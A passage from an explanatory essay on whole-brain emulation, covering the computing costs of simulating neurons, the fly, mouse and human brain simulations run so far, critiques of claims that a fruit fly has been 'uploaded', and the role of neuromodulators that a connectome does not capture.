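A simulator advances in short steps, typically a tenth of a millisecond long. At each step it updates every neuron's voltage. For each neuron that has just fired, it looks up the neuron's targets, reads the strength of each connection from memory and adds it to the target's input. If a target is handled by another processor, the simulator sends that processor a message.

Simulating a neuron takes little arithmetic. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that an integrate-and-fire neuron needs 4 to 40 operations (additions, multiplications and the like) per millisecond of brain time. Memory is a bigger problem. A neuron with 1,000 synapses that fires seven times a second delivers 7,000 signals a second. Each delivery takes one addition, but the processor must first fetch the connection's strength from memory, which can take a hundred times as long. Memory has also fallen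 further behind, because peak processing power has roughly tripled every two years, while memory speed has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. Over ten years, this compounds to about 240-fold for arithmetic, 10-fold for memory and 5-fold for links.

Messages between processors impose a speed limit that extra hardware doesn't remove. A spike takes a millisecond or two to reach its targets, so processors can work independently for about that long before exchanging spikes. A real-time simulation therefore needs up to a thousand rounds of messages a second, and in each round every processor waits for the slowest. Doubling the number of processors halves the arithmetic each one does but doesn't shorten a round of messages.

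### Estimates for a human brain

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that emulating a human brain in real time would require between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ operations a second, depending on the level of detail. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, performs about 1.7 × 10¹⁸, which is more than a thousand times the lowest estimate but more than 500 billion times too slow for the highest. The range was so wide because nobody knew which details mattered, and in 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues still called the hardware requirements "radically uncertain".

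The computing power and memory needed have been estimated for two particular models. The simpler one uses integrate-and-fire neurons. In the other, each neuron has five compartments with separate ion channels, and its synapses weaken or strengthen briefly after use. For a mouse, these models need between 0.3 million and 4 million operations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, so its whole brain needs at most 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which a single current processor can manage. But the models take up 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, and the largest such processors hold 288 gigabytes, so a simulation would need four to eight of them.

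The same figures can be multiplied by 86 billion human neurons:

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Operations a second | 2.6 × 10¹⁶ | 3.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Memory | 1.3 petabytes | 2.6 petabytes |
| Processors of 288 GB needed to hold it | about 4,500 | about 9,000 |

In theory, El Capitan can compute five times as fast as the high estimate requires, and it has twice the required memory. According to Muir's article for the Allen Institute, a human emulation would probably need something like an entire data centre.

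However, the sum gives each human neuron as many synapses as a mouse neuron, and synapses account for most of the computing resources needed. Estimates for the human brain run from 100 to 1,000 trillion synapses, or about 1,200 to 12,000 per neuron. Storing a synapse takes perhaps four bytes for its strength and five for the address of its target, if there are 86 billion possible targets. A thousand trillion synapses would then take up 9 petabytes, or the memory of about 31,000 processors. The correction may not be upwards everywhere in the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a study of macaque cortex in which neurons received two to five times fewer inputs than their counterparts in mice.

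The sum also leaves out communication between processors, because the load it adds depends on the wiring and the machine. Neither model includes neuromodulators, glia or lasting changes in synapses, so neither could form a new memory.

Programmers can reduce the arithmetic by updating a synapse only when a spike arrives. A program that updates every synapse at every step does so 10,000 times a second, even if a synapse carries only seven spikes in that time. Zanichelli and colleagues expect the event-driven approach to cut the arithmetic by a couple of orders of magnitude, though less in a busy network. The approach is hard to apply to neurons with detailed ion channels, and it saves little memory because the computer has to store every connection whether or not a spike uses it.

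### What computers have run

*Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (Wang, Theilman and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of an adult fruit fly's brain on 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips. These chips are *neuromorphic*, meaning they consist of many small cores that each have their own local memory and exchange spikes. The wiring came from FlyWire, a measured connectome with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. The team merged synapses that join the same two neurons, which left 15 million connections. Every simulated neuron is an integrate-and-fire model with the same time constants, and every signal takes 1.8 milliseconds to arrive.

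The chips were orders of magnitude faster than conventional hardware, and their advantage grew when fewer neurons were active. The team's test case suits them well because it stimulates about 20 sugar-sensing neurons, and the activity spreads to only a few hundred others. A walking fly's brain is much more active, and as of 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody had simulated a whole fly brain with all its neurons active at their natural background rates.

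Larger neuromorphic machines exist, but they are further from holding a human brain's synapses than its neurons. Hala Point, at Sandia National Laboratories, can hold 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. It would take 75 such machines to hold the neurons of a human brain, and between about 800 and 8,000 to hold its synapses.

In 2025, a team led by Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute and Tadashi Yamazaki of Japan's University of Electro-Communications simulated a whole mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku. The model has nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. GeekWire reported that each neuron has hundreds of compartments and that the simulation ran at most 32 times slower than real time. That speed is impressive for such a detailed model, but a simulated day would still take about a month. The team built the model from databases of cell types and of pathways between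 regions, which don't specify which individual neurons connect. Its connections therefore don't match those of any real mouse, although the University of Electro-Communications (2025) calls it a "virtual copy of a whole mouse cortex". The cortex also contains only about an eighth of a mouse's neurons.

The human-sized Fudan model described earlier has far more neurons, but they are much simpler. Lu, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, divided the brain into small cubes and used a scan of water diffusion to estimate how likely neurons in one cube were to connect to neurons in another. They then generated connections at random using those probabilities. The scan can't show which way a connection runs, so they had to assume directions. The integrate-and-fire neurons and their 47.8 trillion synapses ran on 14,012 graphics processors.

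One second of brain time took 65 seconds to simulate when neurons fired seven times a second on average, 78.8 seconds at 15 and 118.8 seconds at 30. Quadrupling the number of spikes less than doubled the time. If the trend continues down to zero, even a silent brain would take about 50 seconds, so most of the time at low firing rates goes to work the computer does whether or not neurons fire. The simulation also used time steps of one millisecond. Compared with much finer steps, these produced voltage errors of about 5 percent after one simulated second, and the errors grew over longer runs. Steps of a tenth of a millisecond would be more accurate but require ten times as many updates.

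Zanichelli and colleagues describe an earlier model of the human cerebellum on Japan's K computer, with connections drawn from statistical distributions. The newest of these projects is *CerebroSim* (2026), a whole-brain simulator for the LineShine supercomputer. Its scale is 100 trillion synapses, twice that of the Fudan model and equal to the low estimate for a human brain. No measured connectome is close to that size, so its wiring must also be generated.

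| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Speed | Wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly brain, Loihi 2 | 140,000 | 50 million | Point | Orders of magnitude faster than conventional hardware | Measured |
| Mouse cortex, Fugaku | Nearly 10 million | 26 billion | Hundreds of compartments | At most 32 times slower than real time | Generated |
| Human cerebellum, K computer | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | Point | 578 times slower | Generated |
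| Human brain, Fudan | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Point | 65 to 119 times slower | Generated |

### IBM's cat

In 2009, Dharmendra Modha of IBM announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's brain, with 1.617 billion neurons and 8.87 trillion synapses. According to *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), a paper on the Fudan platform, it ran about 643 times slower than real time when its neurons fired an average of once per second, and the slowdown grew in proportion to the firing rate. Henry Markram, who led the rival Blue Brain project in Lausanne, wrote to IBM's chief technology officer, calling the announcement a "scam" and the simulation "nowhere near a cat-scale brain simulation". He objected that Modha's neurons were too simple. Blue Brain's neurons had hundreds of compartments each and were based on recordings from real cells.

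Sebastian Seung retells the quarrel in Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, an excerpt from one of his books. He agrees that Markram's neurons were more realistic but thinks the letter cast doubt on both projects. He argues that anyone can solve a huge number of equations and call the result a brain, and that Blue Brain had no well-defined criterion of success either. Blue Brain also lacked a connectome. Its software connected neurons at random wherever their branches touched, a rule that experiments had already contradicted in some cases.

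Seung was right, and his argument applies to speed as well as size. If a programmer shuffled all of a model's connection strengths and adjusted the neurons to keep the firing rates the same, the model would lose whatever it had captured of a particular brain, but the computer would still do the same work per spike and finish in about the same time.

Zanichelli and colleagues describe a recent version of the Blue Brain model, with 4.2 million neurons, that reproduced results from several laboratory experiments, including some in which researchers had switched off selected neurons. But as with the lobster circuits, reproducing these results doesn't confirm that the parameters are right.

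The Fudan model's close match to a man's brain signals is weak evidence that the model is accurate. At rest, its simulated scanner signals had a correlation of 0.93 with the real signals of the man whose brain scan supplied its wiring, but the team had tuned the model to those same signals. They tuned it using a network of only 200 million neurons with about 100 synapses each, and Lu and colleagues report that much larger networks produced highly consistent signals. Because the test gives nearly the same result for 200 million neurons as for 86 billion, it can't show that the other 85.8 billion are correct. When the team instead fed the model signals fitted to activity in the man's visual cortex as he rated pictures, the average correlation across the brain was 0.53.

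They also checked the computation by inserting a small test network into the large one and comparing its spikes with those of the same network run on an ordinary processor. The spike times matched exactly, so the supercomputer was solving the equations correctly, though the test did not show whether those equations were right for a brain.

### What more biology would cost

Simulating neurons in detail requires many times more arithmetic. The table below uses Zanichelli and colleagues' operation counts per neuron and leaves out synapses. It assumes 1,000 operations per millisecond for each compartment with explicit ion channels, which is within their range, and multiplies this by the number of compartments.

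| Neuron model | Operations a second per neuron | For 86 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | 4,000 to 40,000 | up to 3.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Ion channels, one compartment | 1 million | 8.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| Ion channels, five compartments | 5 million | 4.3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Ion channels, 300 compartments | 300 million | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ |

The last row would need about fifteen El Capitans running at their peak, which real programs seldom reach.

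Simulating the brain's chemistry takes little computation if a model tracks only neuromodulator levels in small volumes of tissue, but it takes a lot of memory if the model also tracks molecules inside each synapse. Suppose a model divides a brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres into cubes a tenth of a millimetre wide and updates the levels of ten neuromodulators in each cube ten times a second. At 20 operations per update, this adds 2.4 × 10¹² operations a second, about a quarter of one percent of the lowest estimate from 2008. Early builders who leave out dopamine will therefore probably do so because they don't know where it acts, not because their computers are too slow. Storing the concentrations of 100 kinds of molecule at each of 100 trillion synapses, at four bytes each, would take 40 petabytes, or the memory of about 140,000 processors.

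Learning in synapses slows a simulation mainly by adding memory traffic. Under a common rule, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse strengthens if the upstream neuron fires just before the downstream one, and weakens if the order is reversed. Each time a neuron fires, the program must therefore access its incoming synapses as well as its outgoing ones, and write new strengths as well as read old ones. This at least doubles the traffic to and from memory.

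Learning also rules out some ways of fitting a model into a chip's memory. One fly neuron receives input from 10,356 others, while each Loihi 2 core has only 128 kilobytes for synapses. Wang and colleagues let all of a neuron's inputs with the same strength share one entry in memory, so no neuron needed more than 165 entries. Inputs can share an entry only while their strengths remain equal, so this method works only for a brain that never learns. The team's other layout stored the connections separately, but it took 20 chips instead of 12 and still required limiting the most connected neurons to 4,096 inputs.

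Growing new connections would slow the emulation further. Lu and colleagues cut the heaviest traffic between processors by up to half by carefully choosing which neurons to place together. If the wiring changed, that arrangement would gradually get worse, and the computer would have to pause now and then to move neurons.

### The missing wiring

An emulation also needs a map of the brain's connections, which faster computers won't supply, and no complete map (a connectome) exists for any mammal. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 percent of the brain, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. By early 2025, people had checked and corrected only about 1,700 of its axons, the long fibres that carry spikes to other cells. Current projects aim for ten cubic millimetres. The largest human sample is also about a cubic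 millimetre, less than a millionth of a brain. Software identified around 16,000 cells in it, of which people had fully checked 104. If a human-sized model ran in real time today, nearly all of its individual connections would therefore be invented, so it would not be a copy of any particular person's brain.

A complete map of a human brain is probably much further off than the hardware. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that scanning one within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes at current speeds. The images would fill at least 2 zettabytes before compression, about an eighth of the world's estimated digital storage in 2025. Compression can shrink them by up to 128 times without spoiling the tracing of neurons. Tracing is improving faster than scanning, and a recent AI system reportedly lets people check reconstructed neurons 84 times as fast.

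## What the fly and worm models show

Researchers have mapped the complete connectome of the fruit fly, but not of any mammal. Since 2024, several groups have run models of the fly's whole brain without knowing how much biological detail such a model needs. Flies are cheap and easy to experiment on, so researchers can check these models against living animals, neuron by neuron.

### A whole brain with one adjustable number

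Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built the best-tested of these models. They used FlyWire, the same map of a female fly's brain that the Loihi 2 simulation used, and included 127,400 of its neurons. Every neuron is an identical leaky integrate-and-fire unit that rests at −52 millivolts and fires at −45. Two equations govern it:

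dv/dt = (g − (v − E)) / 20 ms

dg/dt = −g / 5 ms

As before, v is the voltage and E its resting value, while g is the input from other neurons, which fades within a few milliseconds. When a neuron fires, each neuron it contacts receives the signal 1.8 milliseconds later, and that neuron's g changes by

w = ± (number of synapses) × 0.275 millivolts

The connectome supplies the number of synapses. The model assigns each connection a sign, excitatory or inhibitory, based on the neuron's transmitter, which software infers from the appearance of the neuron's synapses in the microscope images. Neurons that release GABA or glutamate are treated as inhibitory and all others as excitatory. The excitatory group includes the 7 percent of neurons that release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine, so the model treats these modulators as ordinary fast transmitters.

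The team took every constant except the 0.275 from earlier work. They chose that value so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would make one feeding motor neuron fire at about 80 percent of its maximum rate.

When a neuron at rest receives one spike through ten synapses, its input jumps by 2.75 millivolts but fades before the voltage can fully respond, so the voltage rises by only 0.43 millivolts. A single spike would have to arrive through about 162 synapses to make the neuron fire. If the upstream neuron fires 100 times a second, about 50 synapses are enough, because the effects of successive spikes add up.

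No neurons in the model fire without stimulation. The experimenter makes chosen sensory neurons fire at random times, at a set average rate, and records which other neurons respond. Each experiment consists of 30 runs, each simulating one second. A run takes about five minutes on one processor thread, or about 300 times slower than real time.

### Tests on feeding and grooming

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts the tube's largest segment. When Shiu and colleagues made the model's sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second, MN9 fired in every run. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, keeping the overall distribution the same, MN9 fired in only one of 100 simulations. The response therefore depends on the measured wiring, not just on the overall mix of strong and weak connections.

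Earlier experiments had identified ten cell types that respond to sugar and can trigger feeding. All ten responded in the model, and eight of them could activate MN9. The model did less well at predicting which cell types are necessary for the response to sugar. Five of the ten are necessary in flies, but only three of those five had a clear effect when silenced in the model.

The model also predicted that certain taste neurons, labelled by a receptor called Ir94e, suppress feeding unless the sugar signal is strong. Researchers had thought that these neurons, which respond to low concentrations of salt, attract flies. When the team used light to switch on the neurons in living flies, the flies extended the proboscis less often to weak sugar water but still responded to strong sugar water. This is better evidence than the ten known cell types, because nobody knew the answer when the team ran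 the model.

Feeding isn't a fully independent test, because the team used that circuit to set the model's one free constant, so they also tested grooming. When dust or a touch disturbs a fly's antennae, sensory neurons at their base start a chain of activity that makes the fly wipe them with its forelegs. Starting from 147 of these sensory neurons, the model identified the main neurons that earlier experiments had found in the chain. It also predicted that one group of sensory neurons would barely activate a neuron called aBN1, despite making 78 synapses onto it, while another group, with 103 synapses, would activate it strongly. Recordings from flies confirmed both predictions. In the model, the weaker group also excites three inhibitory neurons that suppress aBN1. From the direct connections alone, one would expect both groups to activate it.

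### What 91 and 95 percent count

People often quote the model's accuracy as 91 or 95 percent, and both figures depend heavily on a single experiment. Shiu and colleagues had fly strains in which light activates a single cell type, and they located 106 of those cell types in the connectome. They activated each type at 50 spikes a second in the model and with light in ten flies, and noted whether the proboscis lifted.

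| | Flies lifted the proboscis | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted that they would | 10 cell types | 1 |
| Model predicted that they would not | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 percent. But only 14 types had any effect on real flies, so predicting "no effect" every time would have scored 87 percent. The model identified 10 of the 14 and wrongly predicted an effect for one other type, which is more informative than its overall accuracy.

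The paper's 91 percent figure covers all 164 predictions that the team could test, including the 106 in this experiment. Without those 106, the figure falls to 84 percent, or about 49 of 58. The 95 percent figure appears in the launch text for a later project, reposted by Human Progress, in the claim that the model "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy". That claim isn't in the paper, and the figure most likely comes from the 101 correct predictions out of 106 in this experiment.

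Most of the predictions behind these percentages are yes-or-no answers, such as whether a neuron responds to water or whether silencing it reduces feeding, so they don't measure how closely the model's activity follows a fly's from moment to moment. Shiu and colleagues write that the model's absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate. All of the predictions concern two short reflexes whose sensory and output neurons are known.

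### Where the model went wrong

Some of the model's errors are easy to trace to what it leaves out. In living flies, activating a cell type called Phantom triggers feeding, but in the model it does nothing. Phantom is probably inhibitory, and it connects strongly to another inhibitory cell type, which in turn connects to a neuron that promotes feeding. The team suspects that Phantom triggers feeding by inhibiting the second cell type, which would otherwise suppress that neuron. In the model every neuron is silent until something excites it, so the second cell type is already silent and inhibiting it has no effect.

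The model also made a different error, predicting that a cell type called Usnea was unimportant when flies need it to start feeding. The team guessed that Usnea communicates through neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that can act on cells a neuron isn't wired to. In Usnea cells only, they suppressed a gene needed to process neuropeptides, and the flies behaved as if Usnea were silent. This suggests that the connectome includes the cell but not its most important output. The researchers noticed the error only because they already knew what Usnea does in a living fly.

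The model was still 85 to 88 percent accurate when the team changed the free constant by 30 percent in either direction and adjusted the stimulation to compensate. Whether connections were set to excite or inhibit mattered more. Glutamate, which about a quarter of the fly brain's neurons release, can do either, depending on the receptor. When the team treated it as excitatory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and the false-alarm rate in the light experiment rose from 1 to 16 percent.

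### One wiring diagram, three answers

The motion-vision model by Lappalainen and colleagues relies much more on fitting. It has 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections, but neurons of the same type share parameter values, which leaves 734 free parameters. Its wiring is a composite of local reconstructions, repeated across 721 identical columns of the visual system. The team trained 50 versions with this wiring on video clips, without any recordings of neurons.

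They then compared the versions' activity with the results of 26 earlier studies. Experimenters had established whether 32 cell types respond more to light appearing or disappearing. The versions' median prediction was right for all 32, and the prediction of the version that detected motion best was right for 30.

The versions differed more in direction. In a real fly, a cell type called T4c responds to upward motion. In some versions of the model it also responded to upward motion, in others it responded to downward motion, and in a third group it had no preferred direction. The upward versions had the lowest average error on the training task, 5.297, but the downward versions averaged 5.316, and a difference of less than half a percent is weak evidence for choosing between them. An experimenter who has recorded T4c can discard the wrong versions, and those that remain also match the real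 fly for two of the cell types that feed into T4c.

The team also tried the correct wiring with random parameters. These networks predicted the preference for light or dark well but direction badly. Some properties of a circuit evidently follow from its wiring and signs alone, while others also require the neurons' own properties to be right.

### Eon's fly

Eon Systems is a San Francisco company that wants to emulate human brains, and Philip Shiu is its head of engineering. In March 2026 it released a video in which a virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae, walks on and eats. Beside the fly, a cloud of dots shows activity in its simulated brain. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the system, which joins Shiu's brain model to an existing physical model of a fly's body with 87 joints, called NeuroMechFly. They run in a loop:

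1. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, makes the corresponding sensory neurons fire.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds of simulated time.
3. A program reads the activity of a few neurons and converts it into simple commands, such as a speed or a turn.
4. The body carries out the commands for 15 milliseconds, and whatever it now touches or tastes becomes the next input.

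Most of the neurons read in the third step are descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Eon picked the neurons from the literature by hand and manually set how strongly each one affects the body. Two control steering, one controls forward speed and a few trigger grooming, while MN9 represents feeding. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, and they work in groups.

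A separate controller, not the brain model, moves the legs. Engineers trained it to imitate the walking of real flies. In a living fly, roughly 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord do this, and Eon's model includes none of them. Lappalainen's model calculates the activity of the fly's visual neurons and passes it to the brain model, but Eon calls this activity "decorative" because it hardly affects behaviour.

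Eon says its simulated fly largely lacks internal state, plasticity, learning and hormonal changes, so it can't become hungry or full, and its past doesn't affect how it reacts. Its neurons have no shape and no variety of ion channels. Eon adds that 15 milliseconds may be too slow for some behaviours. In that time a signal can cross about eight synapses in sequence, so a real fly's brain would already be responding to the consequences of its own movements. Eon also warns against taking the simulation as proof that structure alone can produce the animal's full behaviour.

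### Whether anyone uploaded a fly

The publicity was less careful. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly, and the launch text called it "the first multi-behavior brain upload". Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, a neuroscientist, objected that the video would look much the same if the connectome were replaced by a simple script telling the fly to groom if it is dusty, feed if it touches sugar and otherwise walk forward. The controllers already contain the movements, so anything that switches them on at suitable moments will produce fly-like behavior.

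He is right about the video, but his objection is weaker against the brain model behind it. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connections, sugar almost never activated MN9, so a fly with a shuffled brain would probably not eat even when standing on food. The wiring does seem to determine when Eon's fly feeds, though almost all the evidence for this comes from the 2024 experiments rather than the video. Choosing among a handful of ready-made actions is also a very small part of what a fly's brain does.

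Andregg replied that there are different levels of uploading. Researchers do grade emulations this way, and by neuron count alone the model meets the 90 percent rule described earlier. But on his usage, Shiu's model was already a partial upload in 2024, before it had a body. The model also captures little of the individual fly whose brain was mapped. It gives every neuron the same electrical properties, and nobody can now test what that fly had learned.

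Shiu conceded more in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, which quotes him as saying that the result is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer "digital twin or an embodied model". "Embodied model" is accurate, but "digital twin" is hardly a weaker claim than "upload", since it usually means a model of one particular thing, kept up to date with measurements of it.

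At the launch, outsiders couldn't check how much the brain model contributed. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon had published the code for the brain but not for its connection to the body, which was the new part. The company also said it planned to emulate a mouse within two years. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, and no one has yet mapped its connectome.

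### A worm's brain in a fly's body

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her colleagues posted *The digital sphinx*, a deliberately absurd experiment. They connected a jointed virtual fly body in a physics simulator, like NeuroMechFly's, to a model of the nervous system of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons and no legs.

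The worm network sat between two artificial networks. One converted sensory signals from the fly's body into input for the worm's neurons, and the other converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The team kept the worm network fixed and trained the other two by deep reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and adjusts a network to earn a higher reward. The reward was for moving as real flies do, and after training the fly walked.

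Since a worm's connectome can't contain instructions for controlling six legs, the skill must have come mostly from the trained networks. Brunton and her colleagues suggest that a randomly connected network would have worked just as well as the worm's connectome. Almost any complicated network turns its input into many different patterns of activity, which a trained network can combine into whatever output is needed.

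The experiment shows why anyone who trains a link between a connectome and a body should repeat the training with the connectome shuffled, or with a random network in its place. If the animal walks equally well, its walking is no evidence that the connectome matters. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, who wasn't involved, recommended this control in The Transmitter. Passing it would not establish fidelity. In one comparison, a controller wired like a fly's brain learned to move a fly's body with less practice than controllers of other designs. This suggests that the wiring suits the task, but the activity inside the trained network may still be unlike a fly's.

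Brunton's team hadn't run the control themselves, and one of the three reviewers whose comments eLife published asked them to. The reviewer proposed a random network, a shuffled connectome and some other simple system as replacements for the worm. The reviewer also supported the paper's message but thought it applied well beyond Eon, to other published models whose parameters come from reinforcement learning. The review added that copying a short stretch of movement may be an easy task, in which case success would mean little even for a model built entirely from biological data.

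Two reviewers doubted that the worm's brain was as irrelevant as it looked. Worms crawl by bending rhythmically from side to side, and walking is rhythmic too, so the trained model may have used a real rhythm in the worm's circuit to time its steps. The team could test this with a behaviour that isn't rhythmic, such as navigating by sight. One reviewer also asked how the team would have discovered that the model was meaningless if they had used a fly's brain instead. They could partly answer that with a shuffled control, but to learn whether the model's internal activity is right, they would also have to compare it with recordings from flies.

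It is less clear how much of this applies to Eon's fly. The Transmitter reports that Eon used deep reinforcement learning to join the parts, while Eon says it set the links by hand and trained a walking controller by imitation. On either account, the walking came from training, so it isn't evidence about the brain model. Srinivas Turaga, who co-authored the vision model, told The Transmitter that a random network attached to the body this way might also produce a walking fly, and that Eon hadn't published enough detail to tell.

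### The male fly and the video games

On 3 September 2026, an international team published a map of a male fly's central nervous system. *New map of a male fly central nervous system* (Live Science) reports that the map covers more than 166,000 neurons, and *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* (Leong, 2026) reports about 125 million connections. *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, 2026) emphasises that scientists can now compare male and female brains synapse by synapse.

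For emulation, the nerve cord is the more important addition. It lets modellers follow a signal from a taste neuron through the brain to the motor neurons of the legs, without using a trained controller for part of the path. The map ends at the motor neurons, so modellers still need another source for how muscles turn spikes into force.

Within days, programmers were using the map to play video games. Gizmodo (2026) describes a project by Alex Wormuth in which each frame of the shooting game Doom stimulates the fly's sensory neurons, and the resulting activity controls the game. When the player takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons, which is meant to teach the network to avoid damage. In another project, by Jessica Paquette, Super Mario jumps around and repeatedly bumps into walls.

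*Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) examines how such demonstrations work. Most of those whose code Mineault could find don't run a full loop from sensation to movement. In Beat Saber, players slice blocks in time to music. The developer of the fly version said that it was overtrained on a single song and failed on others. The network made little use of what the fly saw and had mostly learned one sequence of moves.

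Other projects trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome, as the digital sphinx did. Others ran backpropagation, the standard method for training artificial networks, through the connectome itself. If the training changes the connection strengths, the network keeps the layout of the fly's connections but not their original strengths. Mineault enjoys these projects but concludes that the connectome is "beside the point" in them, and that a complete loop through an intact connectome is still a research problem.

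Wiring alone explains as much as it does in a fly because fly brains are much alike, and their wiring provides many functions that a mammal's cortex acquires through learning. For example, a ring of neurons serves as a compass, with a bump of activity that moves around it as the fly turns. The ring's connections are enough to explain most of this. A synapse count captures only roughly what a mammal has learned, so Shiu's success with synapse counts is weak evidence that the same method would work in a mouse.

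### Why the worm still has no convincing emulation

Researchers published the first nearly complete wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986. *Connectomes*, a commentary in eLife, notes that the whole animal has only about 1,000 cells. A laptop can run simple models of its 302 neurons far faster than real time, so computing power hasn't been the obstacle for decades. Yet one reviewer of the digital sphinx paper called the many attempts to model the worm's nervous system and behaviour "largely unsatisfying".

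The worm's wiring diagram, like others, lacks some information, including whether each connection is excitatory or inhibitory. Many of the worm's neurons change their voltage smoothly instead of firing ordinary spikes, so the integrate-and-fire equation used for the fly fits them poorly. Shiu and colleagues cite recordings in which the anatomy poorly predicted how activity spread through the worm's nervous system, partly because its neurons also signal outside their synapses, for instance with peptides.

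Errors in individual neurons may also matter more in a small nervous system. Many of the worm's neurons have a specific job, and if a model gets one wrong, there are few similar neurons to compensate. In a larger brain, independent errors in thousands of similar neurons may partly cancel out. That is somewhat encouraging for emulating large brains with simple neurons, but the errors would not cancel out if an omission pushed all the neurons in the same direction.

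Fly models also look more successful than worm models because fly modellers have set themselves easier tests. Shiu and colleagues asked which neurons take part in two reflexes over one second. OpenWorm, the best-known worm project, set out to reproduce the whole animal, which no fly model has come close to doing.

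## Neuromodulators and neuropeptides

In worms, flies, fish and people, many of the signals in the nervous system don't pass through its wiring. Neurons release neuromodulators and neuropeptides into the surrounding fluid, and the molecules drift to other cells. A crude emulation would include nearly all the neurons that send and receive these signals but would omit the signals.

### How modulators act

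At an ordinary fast synapse, the transmitter opens ion channels in the next cell and disappears within milliseconds. Neurons pack neuropeptides and many other modulators into dense-core vesicles, tiny sacs that can release their contents away from any synapse. According to *Neuroendocrine modulation sustains the C. elegans forward motor state*, these molecules may diffuse over long distances, and they last longer than ordinary transmitters. Other modulators arrive in the blood.

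Most modulators bind to G protein-coupled receptors, which alter the cell's ion channels or synapses indirectly, by activating a protein inside the cell that starts a chain of reactions. If some of the neuron's potassium channels close, for example, it leaks less current and fires more in response to the same input. A synapse may release more or less transmitter per spike. The effects last from seconds to hours.

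The integrate-and-fire neuron can represent this with one extra variable, m, the level of a modulator around the cell:

θ = θ₀ − a · m

w = w₀ · (1 + b · m)

dm/dt = (r − m) / τₘ

Here θ₀ and w₀ are the threshold and the connection strength without the modulator, and r is the modulator level that the current rate of release would eventually produce. The time constant τₘ can range from seconds to hours. The sensitivities a and b depend on the cell's receptors. The neuron fires more easily if a is positive and less easily if a is negative, and a is zero if the neuron lacks the receptor. A connectome gives a rough value for w₀, but no values for a, b, r or τₘ.

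An electron microscope shows dense-core vesicles as dots with dark centres, so an anatomist can tell that a neuron probably releases some modulator. The image doesn't show which peptide the vesicles hold, which cells carry its receptors, or how much of it was present when the animal died. An anatomist can't work out the targets from the synapses either, because a target may not touch the releasing cell. Recordings from living brains don't yet provide enough of the missing information. Zanichelli and colleagues consider modulators and peptides even harder to track on a large scale than spikes, and describe coverage as sparse.

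Some control of excitability does act through synapses. *Connectomes* describes a study that mapped every synapse onto the axons of 1,314 neurons descending into a male fly's nerve cord. The researchers predicted from this map that a group of eight neurons would modulate the fly's escape circuit. When they activated those neurons with light, the main escape neuron became easier to excite. A model built from the map would at least include these synapses.

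### One circuit, several rhythms

The clearest evidence that wiring alone doesn't determine a circuit's output comes from the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of 26 to 30 neurons that moves the stomach of a crab or lobster. It contains the lobster circuit that Prinz and colleagues modelled. Researchers worked out its connections decades ago, can recognise each type of neuron in every animal, and can keep the ganglion alive in a dish while they add chemicals.

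The ganglion produces two main rhythms. The pyloric rhythm, which filters food, runs all the time and repeats about once a second. The gastric mill rhythm, which works the stomach's teeth, repeats every 6 to 10 seconds. *Coupling between fast and slow oscillator circuits in Cancer borealis is temperature-compensated* explains that researchers can evoke the gastric mill rhythm by stimulating neurons outside the ganglion that send modulators to it. Some neurons switch from one rhythm to the other.

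Different modulators change the rhythms in different ways. According to Occidental College's course page *Cognitive Science 320*, two types of neuron in the pyloric rhythm, PD and LP, normally take turns firing bursts. With serotonin, PD fires three bursts for each long burst of LP, and a third type, PY, stops firing. *Neuropeptide Modulation Enables Biphasic Internetwork Coordination via a Dual-Network Neuron* describes a neuron, LPG, that usually takes part only in the pyloric rhythm. When researchers add a particular peptide and silence LP, LPG alternates between short, fast bursts in time with the pyloric rhythm and long, slow ones in time with the gastric mill.

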